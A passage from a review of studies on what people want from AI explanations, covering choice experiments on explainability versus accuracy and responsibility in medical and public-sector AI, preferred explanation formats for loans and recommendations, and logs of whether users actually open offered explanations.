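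| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106); less explainable (-0.270); no explanation (-0.836) | 1.942 |
| Discrimination | System tested for biased decisions (0.602); not tested (-0.602) | 1.204 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267); somewhat better (0.052); equally good (-0.319) | 0.586 |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123); treatment planning (-0.123) | 0.246 |
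| Severity of disease | Less severe disease only (0.060); less severe and very severe disease (-0.060) | 0.120 |

The part-worths of each attribute add up to zero, so a negative part-worth means only that a level is less attractive than the average for that attribute.

Suppose two systems differ only in explanation and performance. System A is as explainable as a physician and performs equally well, so it scores 1.106 - 0.319 = 0.787. System B performs significantly better than a physician but offers no explanation, so it scores -0.836 + 0.267 = -0.569. A leads by 1.356, and the logit formula predicts that about 80% of people would choose it. If a physician is responsible for B's decisions but the AI system is responsible for A's, B's total rises to 1.331 and A's falls to -1.113, so about 92% would choose B. These percentages are only rough predictions because they treat the average part-worths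 as those of one typical person.

The formula also assumes that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) points out this weakness in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, the protocol for a British experiment. Suppose an explained and an unexplained system each attract half of the choices, and a hospital then adds a near-copy of the explained one. The formula predicts a third of the choices for each system, but the two explained systems would probably split the half that the original one had. Models that let preferences differ between people, as the Danish one does, reduce this problem.

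### From part-worths to importance

Researchers usually measure an attribute's importance by dividing its range (its highest part-worth minus its lowest) by the sum of all the attributes' ranges. In the Danish survey, the six ranges add up to 7.898, so the importance of explanation is 1.942 / 7.898, or about 25%, and the importance of performance is 0.586 / 7.898, or about 7%.

The published figures are slightly different, at 27.3% and 6.6%. Ploug and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them, but dividing each attribute's highest part-worth by the sum of the six highest part-worths, 4.058, reproduces all six published figures. For explanation, this gives 1.106 / 4.058 = 27.3%, and for performance 0.267 / 4.058 = 6.6%. The researchers might instead have used a more complicated method, such as calculating a percentage for each respondent and averaging the results.

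This rule gives explanation slightly more weight than the ranges do, because the highest part-worth for explanation is more than half its range, while the one for performance is less than half. The order of the attributes is the same either way. The two methods would give the same answer if every attribute had two levels, because the highest part-worth is always half the range with two levels, but it may not be with three.

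Averaging over respondents can make a bigger difference. Suppose one person wants hospitals to use AI only for mild illness, and another wants just as strongly for them to use it for severe illness too. Their part-worths cancel out, so the range of the averages is zero, even though severity mattered to both. Calculating importance for each person before averaging avoids this cancellation.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, gave an adapted version of the Danish survey to 596 Singaporeans. Explanation had an importance of 27.7%, almost the same as the published Danish figure. But severity had about 11%, compared with 1.5% in Denmark, and responsibility had 31.5%, compared with 46.8%. These differences may arise because Toh and colleagues analysed percentages for individual respondents, which raises the score of any attribute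 on which people disagree and lowers the others. Singaporeans may care less than Danes about who is responsible, but these percentages are not good evidence for it.

Toh and colleagues also report that their respondents valued explainability more than a doctor's responsibility, because "can be explained like a doctor's" had the highest part-worth of any level. This comparison has the same problem of unequal numbers of levels. The top level of a three-level attribute can have a higher part-worth than the top level of a two-level attribute, even when the two-level attribute has the wider range. Only differences between levels of the same attribute have a clear meaning, so the importance figures, which put responsibility first, are the better guide.

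### What the Danish respondents could not choose

The lowest level of performance in the Danish survey was "equally good" as a physician. To get an explanation, respondents could therefore give up an improvement on a doctor's care, but could not accept care worse than a doctor's.

Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a performance level worse than physicians' would probably have changed the result. They left it out because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt such a system, and that doctors or courts would probably stop any hospital that tried. That forecast is reasonable, but their conclusion that people take explainability to be "considerably more important than performance" applies only to AI that performs at least as well as a doctor.

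The missing level could change the importance scores substantially. If the researchers had added "much worse than a physician", and its part-worth had been 3 points below that of "equally good", the range for performance would have grown from 0.586 to 3.586, and its importance from 7% to 33%. The importance of explanation would have fallen from 25% to 18%, even though nobody's feelings about explanations had changed. Performance would become more important than explanation if the added level were more than 1.356 points below "equally good", which is about how far the part-worth fell when an explanation was less good than a doctor's.

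An attribute's importance also depends on which other attributes the researchers include. If they had left out responsibility and people's other part-worths had stayed the same, the importance of explanation would have been 47%. A claim such as "explanation accounts for a quarter of people's preferences" therefore applies only to the six attributes and their particular levels.

The wording of the levels may also have affected the results. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that labels like "somewhat better" may have made accuracy seem less important, because they don't show how many patients would benefit. Ploug and colleagues had considered percentages but worried that they would be hard to understand and would suggest false precision. The British protocol, which concerns tools that help social workers screen reports about children, uses numbers: for every 100 children, the tool might prevent between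 0 and 10 at-risk children from having their cases wrongly closed. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a hiring system wrongly rejects about 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. With numbers like these, researchers can calculate how many more mistakes people would accept in exchange for an explanation.

The Danish survey is more useful on how much explanation people want. Moving from no explanation to one less good than a doctor's added 0.566, and moving from there to one as good as a doctor's added another 1.376. The weaker explanation would therefore provide less than a third of the value of the better one. The survey does not show what a good explanation would contain, because respondents had to imagine for themselves how doctors explain things.

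The Singapore survey has the same main limitation because its lowest level of quality was "as good as a doctor's". It shows that the Danish ranking holds elsewhere under the same conditions, but gives no independent evidence on whether people would accept a less accurate diagnosis in return for an explanation.

### Accuracy as a price

If one of the attributes is a price, researchers can calculate people's stated willingness to pay as a ratio of two coefficients. Suppose an explanation adds 0.6 to utility and each extra euro subtracts 0.2. The average person would then pay up to 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 euros more for a system with an explanation. The same calculation can show how much of something else they value, such as accuracy, people would give up for an explanation.

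König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, used a choice experiment to study public-sector algorithms with more than 3,000 Germans. Some participants chose between algorithms that predict where burglaries will happen, and others between algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each participant made ten choices, each time picking one of two algorithms or no algorithm. The algorithms differed in transparency, effectiveness, cost and whether the developers had involved the people concerned.

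Effectiveness meant the true positive rate, the share of actual burglaries or cancers that an algorithm predicts. For burglaries in the first study, it was 5%, 10% or 15%. Each extra percentage point added about 0.15 to utility. Police insight into how the algorithm generally works added as much utility as 4.5 extra percentage points of effectiveness, which implies a part-worth of about 0.68. In the second study, transparency was worth about 4 percentage points when true positive rates were low and just over 6 when they ranged from 85% to 95%. The results for burglaries and skin cancer were similar.

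König, Felfeli and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. Whether a gain is small depends on how effective the algorithm already is. If an algorithm predicts 5 burglaries in 100, a gain of 4.5 percentage points nearly doubles the number it predicts. If a skin cancer algorithm finds 85 cancers in 100, a gain of 6 points reduces the number it misses from 15 to 9. A person who would give up gains of this size for transparency seems to value it quite highly.

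The claim that effectiveness matters most also depends on how far apart the researchers set the effectiveness rates. In the first study, a difference of ten percentage points was worth about 1.5, more than twice as much as transparency. A difference of three points would have been worth only about 0.45, less than transparency. The exchange rate of 4 to 6 points is more informative than the ranking because it depends less directly on the range the researchers chose.

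Participants seem to have judged each algorithm against the others on the screen, having no sense of what a good prediction rate would be. Those who saw algorithms that predict 5% to 15% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw algorithms that predict 85% to 95%. In the first study, some participants also learned that a human expert predicts only 2.1% of burglaries, but this did not noticeably change their choices.

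"Transparency" here refers to who could examine the algorithm, whereas the Danish survey asked about explanations. At the lowest level, only the software company could see how the algorithm works. At the middle level, the organisation using it could too, and at the highest, independent experts tested it thoroughly. None of these levels gives citizens information about a decision that affects them. Participants valued the two higher levels about equally, perhaps because they took either as a sign that someone was overseeing the algorithm. Danish respondents, by contrast, cared a lot about how good the explanation was.

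### Do indirect questions get more honest answers?

König, Felfeli and colleagues chose the method partly because they distrust direct questions. They argue that people often do not know how much a feature matters to them, and may give the answer that seems most respectable. Saying that transparency is unimportant, for example, may sound careless about fairness. In a choice experiment, people can pick an opaque algorithm because it prevents more burglaries, without commenting on transparency.

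This is plausible and may be one reason why ratings of importance are so high. Participants also often chose effectiveness even after reading a good argument for transparency, that without it biases could go undetected, for example if the algorithm worked less well in some districts. But the researchers did not also ask the same people directly about the trade-off, so they cannot show how much an indirect question changes the answer. The Danish survey was just as indirect, yet explanation ranked well above performance in it, so pressure to give the respectable answer cannot explain why the two experiments differ.

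### When the price is in euros or yen

König also ran an experiment with Wurster and Siewert, *Consumers are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI* (2022), in which more than 1,000 Germans chose between personal AI assistants. People valued assistants that could explain themselves, but minor costs were enough to offset that value. People hardly cared how much energy the assistants used.

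A Japanese experiment on the same kind of product found more support for transparency. Ioku and colleagues asked 833 adults to choose between AI assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. Transparency had the greatest effect on their choices, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024). The experiment used user satisfaction to represent performance, but satisfaction is a loose substitute for accuracy, since people may be satisfied with an assistant partly because they can understand it. Ioku adds that cost "remains a strong factor" and that transparency is still a secondary concern for many consumers, which fits poorly with the main result.

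Both experiments suggest that people prefer an assistant that explains itself if it costs no more. They don't establish how much people would actually pay for one, because economists regularly find that people overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical. Experiments with real money are a better test of what people would pay.

### Twenty-eight experiments on health AI

The Danish survey looks unusual beside other choice experiments in healthcare. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies with 28 experiments, covering 30 combinations of a disease and a use of AI. Most of the studies surveyed the public, and the rest surveyed patients or clinicians. Effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 combinations.

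Explainability ranked first in only one experiment, in which 300 South African university students chose between AI health assistants. According to the review's list of attributes, that experiment did not vary effectiveness. Explainability ranked last in an experiment with 396 Chinese patients.

Only 11 of the 28 experiments varied explainability, and ten of those also varied effectiveness. Effectiveness was the most important attribute in eight of the ten, and responsibility was the most important in the other two, the Danish survey and its adaptation in Singapore. Of the eight, five surveyed patients or the public and three surveyed clinicians. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites similar evidence from outside medicine, an experiment by Horvath and colleagues in which 2,143 people considered AI for processing visas and parking permits. Accuracy had the largest effect on their choices, and transparency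 had a modest effect.

This is fairly strong evidence that lay people usually care more about whether medical AI works than about whether it explains itself. But effectiveness can seem more important when an experiment varies it over a wide range, just as it seemed less important in Denmark, where the range was narrow. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese experiment in which accuracy ran from 60% to 100%, while the time needed for a diagnosis was 0, 15 or 30 minutes. Few patients would accept a 40-point drop in accuracy to save half an hour. Waiting time would probably have counted for more if it had ranged up to three weeks.

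The same caution applies to sums of money. In an experiment on AI advice about medicines, young Chinese adults would pay about 24 yuan (US$3.39) for results that were entirely specific to their symptoms instead of 60% specific, but only 0.83 yuan for language that was moderately easy to follow instead of difficult. The first amount is for a 40-point increase in specificity and the second is for a single step up in readability, so the difference is only weak evidence that they put little value on readability.

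Most studies in the review reported their methods well, covering an average of 84% of the items on a standard checklist. Most of the missing items matter for interpreting the results. Only 14 of the 27 studies reported how they randomised what respondents saw, and only 15 reported how well their model fitted the data. Zhang and colleagues stress that the checklist measures reporting, so a study may have carried out a step properly without reporting it.

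Some people answer choice experiments more carefully than others. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites research by Clayton and colleagues which found that only about 80% of participants answer consistently. When people answer carelessly, their choices depend more on chance, which makes all their part-worths look smaller. If everyone is equally careless, the part-worths shrink together, so the percentages and ratios calculated from them stay the same. But if some groups are more careless than others, a group that seems indifferent to explanations may have been paying less attention. Only one of the 28 experiments tested whether some people's choices were more random than others'.

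All the choices in the review were hypothetical, and none of the studies compared them with what people actually did. Zhang and colleagues note that choice experiments in other areas of healthcare have correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. That test would be hard to repeat here, because few patients get to choose which AI system their hospital uses.

### Why the methods disagree about accuracy

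The slider, the poll, the juries and the choice experiments differed in what they let people give up. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports another poll, of 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Toh and colleagues say that about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was less accurate.

| Method | Least accurate option | How people considered the question | Result |
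|---|---|---|---|
| Slider (Nussberger and colleagues) | "Not at all accurate" | Moved a slider after short instructions | Modest average lean towards accuracy |
| UK poll (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2024) | "Less accurate", by an unstated amount | Picked one of four statements | 8% put accuracy first |
| Patient poll (*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*) | Less accurate than an unexplained system | Answered a survey question | About 70% preferred explainable AI |
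| Citizens' juries (van der Veer and colleagues) | Worse than a human expert | Five days of evidence and discussion | Around 90% chose the most accurate system in medicine, 25% in recruitment and 22% in criminal justice |
| Danish choice experiment (Ploug and colleagues) | As good as a physician | Twelve choices after a short introduction | Importance of 25% for explanation and 7% for performance |
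| German choice experiment (König, Felfeli and colleagues) | 10 percentage points below the best | Ten choices after instructions | Transparency worth about 4 to 6 percentage points |

In medicine, the range of accuracy on offer explains much of the difference between the jurors' and the Danes' choices. The jurors could get an explanation only from a system worse than a human expert, and they overwhelmingly refused it, while the Danes could get one from a system as good as a doctor and usually took it. The same person could easily make both choices. But the range doesn't explain everything, because the jurors were offered the same three levels of accuracy in criminal justice, where they thought explanations more useful, and mostly chose differently.

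Wording affects how large a loss of accuracy people imagine. "Less accurate" could mean one extra mistake in a thousand or one in three. The German experiment gave exact rates, so participants knew how many burglaries or cancers depended on their choice.

The jurors also had five days to learn about the question, whereas participants in the German experiment only had to average five seconds per choice for the researchers to keep their answers. The jurors' views are probably closer to what people would think after some reflection, and the German participants' answers closer to what people think now.

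The most popular statement in the UK poll combined an explanation with a human decision-maker. The Danish experiment tested explanation and responsibility separately, and who was responsible mattered almost twice as much as the explanation. Many people who chose the poll's statement may therefore have wanted someone to answer for the decision more than they wanted to know how the computer reached it, although being responsible for a decision is not quite the same as making it.

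## What kinds of explanation do people ask for?

In experiments on whole systems, an explanation is usually either present or absent, so the results show little about what people want it to contain. Someone refused a loan might want the main reasons, the change that would have led to approval, advice on how to make that change, or an assurance that a person checked the result. Researchers use four main methods to find out which of these options people prefer, and each method tends to miss something.

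### Four ways of asking

Interviews are the most open method because interviewees can raise things that no questionnaire would have listed. But interviewees struggle to describe an explanation they have never seen, and the interviewer's examples can influence them. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 regular Facebook users about the posts, groups and advertisements the site recommends to them. In trial interviews, the word "explainability" meant little to users, so the researchers spoke of "reasoning" and "hints" and gave examples from other sites, such as the label "frequently watched movies". The users' wish for short, non-technical explanations may partly reflect those examples.

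Researchers can also collect the questions people ask a system. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, recruited 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex where most residents are retirees. Participants had to decide whether to adopt an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health wristband for older people. They had 15 minutes to ask anything they liked, then another 15 with a ready-made list of questions, because people can't ask about things they don't know exist.

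Counting questions doesn't show how much people want the answers. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers gave a list of questions to 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. For every question, most or all of the users either knew the answer or were curious about it. But when the interviewer asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said not much.

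A third method is to have people rank sample explanations. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) includes the case of Cora, whose bank rejected her loan application. One message tells her that the bank would have rejected even a much smaller loan, and the other adds "because your Age is 57". Participants choose the message that is more useful to her. This forces a decision, but only between messages the researchers wrote. "Useful" could also mean several things, since Cora can't change her age but might want to complain that the bank considered it.

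Finally, researchers can run choice experiments on explanations instead of whole systems. But participants compare two explanations side by side, whereas a bank normally sends only one.

### Reasons or counterfactuals?

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues compared counterfactuals with lists of features in two choice experiments, with 216 and 960 American Mechanical Turk workers. Each question showed a counterfactual beside a list of features ranked by importance. The list was either one-sided, giving only the features that counted towards the decision, or two-sided, also giving those that counted against it. Participants read about a named person who had seen an advertisement or applied for a loan, and chose the explanation they would prefer in that person's place.

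| Decision | Counterfactual | One-sided list | Two-sided list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement shown | -0.44 | 0.77 | -0.33 |
| Laptop loan approved | -0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Mortgage approved | -1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loan refused (first experiment) | 0.13 | -0.03 | -0.10 |
| Laptop loan refused | -0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mortgage refused | 0.02 | -0.02 | 0.00 |

These part-worths imply that, other things being equal, about 77% of people would choose a one-sided list over a counterfactual to explain an advertisement, and about 86% would choose a two-sided list over a counterfactual to explain an approved laptop loan. After a refusal, counterfactuals were about as popular as lists of reasons, and the differences between formats were too small to be reliable.

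Ramon and colleagues had predicted this from research showing that people prefer to think about positive information. A counterfactual describes how a refused application could have succeeded, or how an approved one could have failed. Participants may also have thought that a refused applicant could act on the information. The experiments can't separate these two explanations. The formats also differed in other ways, since the lists included numerical weights and the counterfactuals could contain awkward double negatives.

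Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 Americans in 2022 about a wider range of explanations. Each participant read one of six scenarios and ranked six explanations of the decision. A "complete" explanation listed all the causes. The others were a counterfactual, a comparison with someone who got the opposite result, a comparison with the person's own past, and two kinds of similar case.

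The complete explanation ranked highest overall, but not in every scenario. For a refused loan, participants most often preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. When a system warned of a high risk of heart trouble, a comparison with a healthier user did about as well.

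Bad news therefore seems to make people more interested in comparisons, but the most popular comparison depends on the decision. The finding about refused loans comes from a single story about a 67-year-old retiree who wanted to renovate her home, and only about a sixth of the participants read it. No story involved an approved loan, so the study can't show whether the counterfactual was popular because the loan was refused or because the decision was about a loan. The results of Ramon and colleagues, which include approvals, suggest that the refusal mattered.

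### Advice on what to change

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes two questions that a refused loan applicant may have: what led to the refusal, and how to improve her chances next time. "If your income had been $10,000 higher, we would have approved your loan" answers the first. An offer to approve the loan if she extends the mortgage from 10 to 20 years answers the second, because she can act on it immediately.

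*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people want such advice. Its 54 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, ranked three messages in each of 15 loan cases. All three messages contained a counterfactual. One gave no advice, one added general advice such as reducing total debt, and one added a specific action such as paying off a car loan. The researchers added background information to the message without advice so that it would not be much shorter than the others. Participants ranked the message with a specific action first in 49% of rankings, the one with general advice in 26% and the one without advice in 25%.

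Participants preferred specific advice half of the time, clearly more often than any other kind of explanation. In one case, Evan earned $30,000 and would have needed to earn $42,000. The explanation advised him to change jobs, take a second job or get a promotion, which several participants called condescending or impolite. One of them said, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done." The bare counterfactual was also relatively popular in three cases where the bank had approved the loan. Some participants liked that it told customers how close they were to a refusal. This is consistent with Ramon and colleagues' findings, because participants here could not choose a list of reasons instead.

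The participants played a loan officer who had to write to a customer, Evan, so they were guessing what he would find insulting. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) cites one other test of this kind of advice, with expert users in healthcare. Neither test involved people whose own loan applications had been rejected.

Advice is useful only if the person can follow it. Programs that search for the smallest change that reverses a decision commonly measure its size as

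distance = sum over features of (change in the feature / range of the feature)

The applicant in the points model needs either $50,000 more income or $10,000 more savings. Suppose incomes in the bank's data span $200,000 and savings span $20,000. The income change then has a distance of 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25 and the savings change has a distance of 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5, so the program selects the income change because its distance is smaller. If the program also multiplies each distance by a weight for how hard she finds the change, with 4 for income and 1 for savings, the distances become 1.0 and 0.5, and it selects the savings change instead.

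In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether such weights match what people want. They first set the weights according to what they thought people would find difficult. The 20 participants preferred the resulting suggestions in only 36% of cases, and otherwise chose the suggestion with the smaller unweighted distance. One participant, for instance, would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less.

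The team then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first session, participants imagined that a lender had refused them and chose between 25 pairs of suggested changes, from which the researchers estimated each person's weights. In the second session, participants preferred suggestions based on their own weights 80% of the time. Participants also had limits on the changes they would consider. One would not consider raising a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments, and another could not see how to earn over 20% more without a new job.

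In 369 comparisons designed to find these limits, participants found both suggestions acceptable in only 32. A bank that gives a customer only one counterfactual could easily choose one the customer would never act on. This result is the best evidence here that applicants want help choosing what to change, although the researchers recruited partly through student mailing lists and nobody had to carry out a change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews other user studies and reports that people prefer personalised plans to generic ones, and that a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs may be worse than a list of features.

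### Reasons that people already believe

The Merlin users saw four kinds of explanation for the app's identifications: a heatmap of the important areas of the photo, a set of similar photos, a list of traits with numerical weights, and boxes drawn around parts of the bird and matched to the same parts in other photos of the species. Fourteen of the 20 users named the boxes as a favourite. They said birders think about birds in parts and teach each other that way. A common complaint about the heatmap was that it was "just highlighting the bird".

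The researchers made up all four explanations because they had no access to Merlin's model, and they told the users this. The users' preference therefore can't depend on how Merlin identifies birds. Only participants who knew about explanation methods asked how faithful such explanations would be. Others may have assumed that any explanation in the app would be true.

Ahn and Alikhani found something similar in written comments. In 135 of the 698 responses, participants justified their ranking by mentioning a particular feature, often one they already thought should matter. One wrote that "income matters". Such comments were less common for medical diagnoses, which participants knew less about. A bank that chose its explanations by popularity might therefore give customers the reasons that sound right to them, even if its model relied on others.

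### How much detail, and when?

In Ramon and colleagues' experiments, people preferred explanations with six features to those with three in every situation except the refused laptop loan, where there was no reliable difference. For a refused mortgage, the part-worths imply that about 64% would choose six. In Ahn and Alikhani's study, the overall favourite was the complete explanation, one of only two that covered all the causes. Participants found its important information harder to pick out, but felt that it helped them understand the decision better than the others did.

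The Facebook users, by contrast, wanted short explanations. One suggested a single sentence saying that the site recommends a group because it resembles another group the user belongs to and shares eight members with it. The setting probably explains this difference. A survey participant is paid to read two explanations, and six features are not many to read. Someone scrolling through Facebook might see an explanation with every recommended post, and one user complained that repetitive advertisements already pushed important posts out of sight.

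Giving detail on request would suit both groups, and designers often recommend it. Some of the Facebook users wanted explanations to appear only with their permission. In the Merlin study, the researchers themselves proposed a simple picture that reveals more when the user taps it. They based the idea on participants' comments but didn't test it. These studies support detail on request as a sensible design, but they don't show that most people would choose it.

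The level of detail people want may also depend on the decision. Ramon and colleagues' participants preferred specific features to general categories for loans, but for advertisements they slightly preferred a category such as "sports websites" to a named site such as basketballnews.com. The researchers suggest that people think more concretely when they have applied for something than when they are browsing. Another possibility is that people dislike reading a list of the exact sites they have visited.

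The Facebook interviews give some support to that second idea. Users understood why they saw products they had searched for on Facebook. They were more disturbed by advertisements for things they had searched for elsewhere or believed they had only discussed with a friend. Some feared that the site was stealing their data. Users wanted explanations mainly for unfamiliar content such as these advertisements, and wanted to know how the site used their information.

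Haque and colleagues interviewed Facebook users, and several of the users' requests for explanations were really requests for control. One user who kept receiving indecent videos after watching one asked Facebook to explain why, but presumably also wanted the videos to stop. The interviewees were aged 18 to 40, mostly students, and used Facebook for at least two hours a day. The researchers first presented the work at a conference in 2023, so it doesn't capture any later change in attitudes.

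The interviews support the idea that people want explanations more after a surprising result. As for bad results, one of Singh and colleagues' participants remarked that a customer with an approved loan "doesn't care what might have happened". But the loan experiments made everyone choose or rank explanations, with no option to decline them all. They therefore show that being refused a loan changes which explanation people prefer, but not whether it makes them want an explanation more.

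### Information about the system

People often want to know whether they can rely on the system at all. Eight of the 20 Merlin users wanted the app to show how confident it was, and others wanted to know which birds or recordings it handled badly. They could use this information to take better photos or to decide when to believe the app. In Schmude and colleagues' interviews, people who thought a system was risky asked why an institution wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

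*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) tested eight kinds of information on labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. 340 US patients compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points more likely patients were to choose a device when its label had the first version of the information instead of the second.

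| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval: stated or absent | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy: high or low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a health professional: stated or absent | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care: stated or absent | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing: opt-in or opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Expert endorsement: stated or absent | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Testing: external or internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
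| Safety checks: proactive or reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

All effects were statistically significant except those of safety checks. Patients learn from both approval and oversight that someone competent has examined the device or its results, which fits the importance of a responsible physician in the Danish choice experiment. None of the eight items explained how the watch reached a particular alert, so the experiment didn't measure how patients would rank such an explanation against the others.

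It also measured what makes a device attractive, which differs somewhat from what patients want to know. A label that reports low accuracy makes people trust the device less, but they would surely want to read that label before buying. Similarly, patients may care a lot about safety checks but see little difference between the two versions offered. The instructions said that the patient's health professional had recommended the device, which may have made privacy and safety seem less pressing than they did to the Facebook users.

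Each patient also rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how people normally encounter a device. Approval, accuracy and oversight again made patients more willing to use the device, but a statement of added value made no detectable difference. Such a statement may matter mainly when patients are comparing the device with one that lacks it.

### Differences between people and roles

Studies disagree partly because their participants had different roles. Merlin's users were decision-makers who wanted to identify a bird, and 14 of them hoped explanations would teach them to do it without the app. A refused applicant doesn't want to learn credit scoring for its own sake. Schmude and colleagues' participants were judging whether anyone should use the system, so it makes sense that they asked about motives.

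People in the same role also differ in the explanations they prefer. Ramon and colleagues gave participants a three-question test of whether they check the first answer that comes to mind. For a refused mortgage, someone scoring one standard deviation above average would choose specific features over general ones about 89% of the time, compared with about 64% for someone one standard deviation below. Scores did not reliably predict whether people preferred three features or six. The test is only a rough guide to thinking style, because it partly measures skill with numbers and some online workers have seen it before.

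Comparisons with other people also divide opinion. Among participants who raised the subject with Ahn and Alikhani, 17 liked being compared with similar or typical people, 14 disliked being compared with similar people, and 13 wanted no comparisons at all. Fifteen participants were dissatisfied, particularly with the use of demographic data, and some mentioned profiling or distrust. These complaints are among the few signs in these studies that people want reasons they could contest. Most of the evidence is about reasons they could act on, because researchers asked about those.

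Preferences also vary with experience. Merlin users who knew little about AI found the numerical weights overwhelming, while some experts wanted more numbers. In the label experiment, a statement that a health professional oversees the device raised willingness to use it by 25 points among people less familiar with AI, but by only 10 among those very familiar with it. It raised willingness by 30 points among people aged 55 and over and by 13 or 14 in the younger groups. The researchers made many comparisons, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. About 78% of the patients had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered for a health research registry. Statements of regulatory approval had much less effect on patients with lower health literacy, so a more typical group of patients might care less about approval than these results suggest.

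## When an explanation is offered, do people look at it?

Most of the studies described so far showed people an explanation and asked what they thought of it. Outside a study, people usually have to notice an explanation and decide to read it. Readers of the news service mentioned earlier said they wanted reasons for its recommendations. The service put the reasons behind a small icon, and only one user in ten looked at any. In a tutoring system, by contrast, 24 of 30 students opened an explanation at least once.

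Researchers log whether people open an optional explanation, time how long they spend on it, track their eye movements, or run randomised tests on live products. All of these measures depend on the product's design as well as on how much people want explanations.

### News readers who said they wanted reasons

In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues studied Blendle, a Dutch service that selects news articles for each user every day. They emailed a questionnaire to 541 users, and 120 replied. When asked whether more information about why Blendle chose an article would be useful, 65 said yes, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no and 5 didn't know. Respondents then rated several explanation formats, from a line such as "Because you like politics" to a bar chart. No format was clearly more popular than the others.

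The team then randomly split all of Blendle's users into two groups for a 24-day test. One group saw an "i" icon on each article that showed a reason when they moved the cursor over it. The other group got no reasons. The group with reasons opened 0.33% more articles per user, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

Only 9.8% of the users in that group saw any reason. About 1% of the users who opened an article had looked at a reason in the two minutes before. The reason seen most often was that the editors considered the article one of the best of the day. This had nothing to do with personalisation, but it was the reason given for the articles at the top of the page.

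The questionnaire and the live test differed in several ways, so their results don't establish that readers asked for reasons and then ignored them. The questionnaire showed the reasons printed on the article's card, where reading them took no effort, while the live test hid them behind an icon. The live test included every user, but only 22% of the people who received the questionnaire answered it, and they may have been unusually interested. The researchers also didn't report whether the people who said yes were the ones who later used the icon.

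The number of articles opened is also a narrow measure, since a useful reason may help a reader skip a dull article. And the test was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. If seeing a reason made people open 10% more articles, and a tenth of users saw one, the group's average would rise by only about 1%. That is less than the margin of error, which the published test statistic implies was more than 2% either way. The test is therefore good evidence that few people will look for reasons hidden behind an icon, but it doesn't establish much about how reasons affect those who read them.

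### What a log of openings can show

Opening an explanation takes more effort than giving a rating, so it is better evidence of interest. But people can only open explanations they have noticed. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied university students who were learning an algorithm with a tutoring system. Whenever the system gave a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less, students could click on "Why am I delivered this hint?" and read up to six pages of explanation. The 24 students who did so at least once opened the explanation for three-quarters of their hints on average. The researchers had shown everyone how to open it, which probably made students more likely to do so. None of the students opened the page that took the most clicks to reach.

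A later study of the same system, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), tested students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of mental effort. Of the 16 who had to click a button to see the explanation, 7 opened it and 3 went beyond its first page. For another 20 students, the first page appeared automatically beside the hint, and 14 of them opened more pages.

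The students who saw the first page automatically also learned more. They made 70% of the possible improvement between tests before and after the session, compared with 20% for the others. The effect is surprisingly large for a small change to the screen, and the 2019 study found no overall difference in learning between students with and without explanations. Still, the result suggests that some people who would not open an explanation could benefit from seeing it.

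Length also matters. In a test of a tool that finds security flaws in code, 12 of 16 participants opened short explanations of individual steps, but only 6 opened a longer optional one (*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, 2026). These participants were not lay people, but the pattern fits the Facebook users' wish for short explanations.

### Explanations of advertisements

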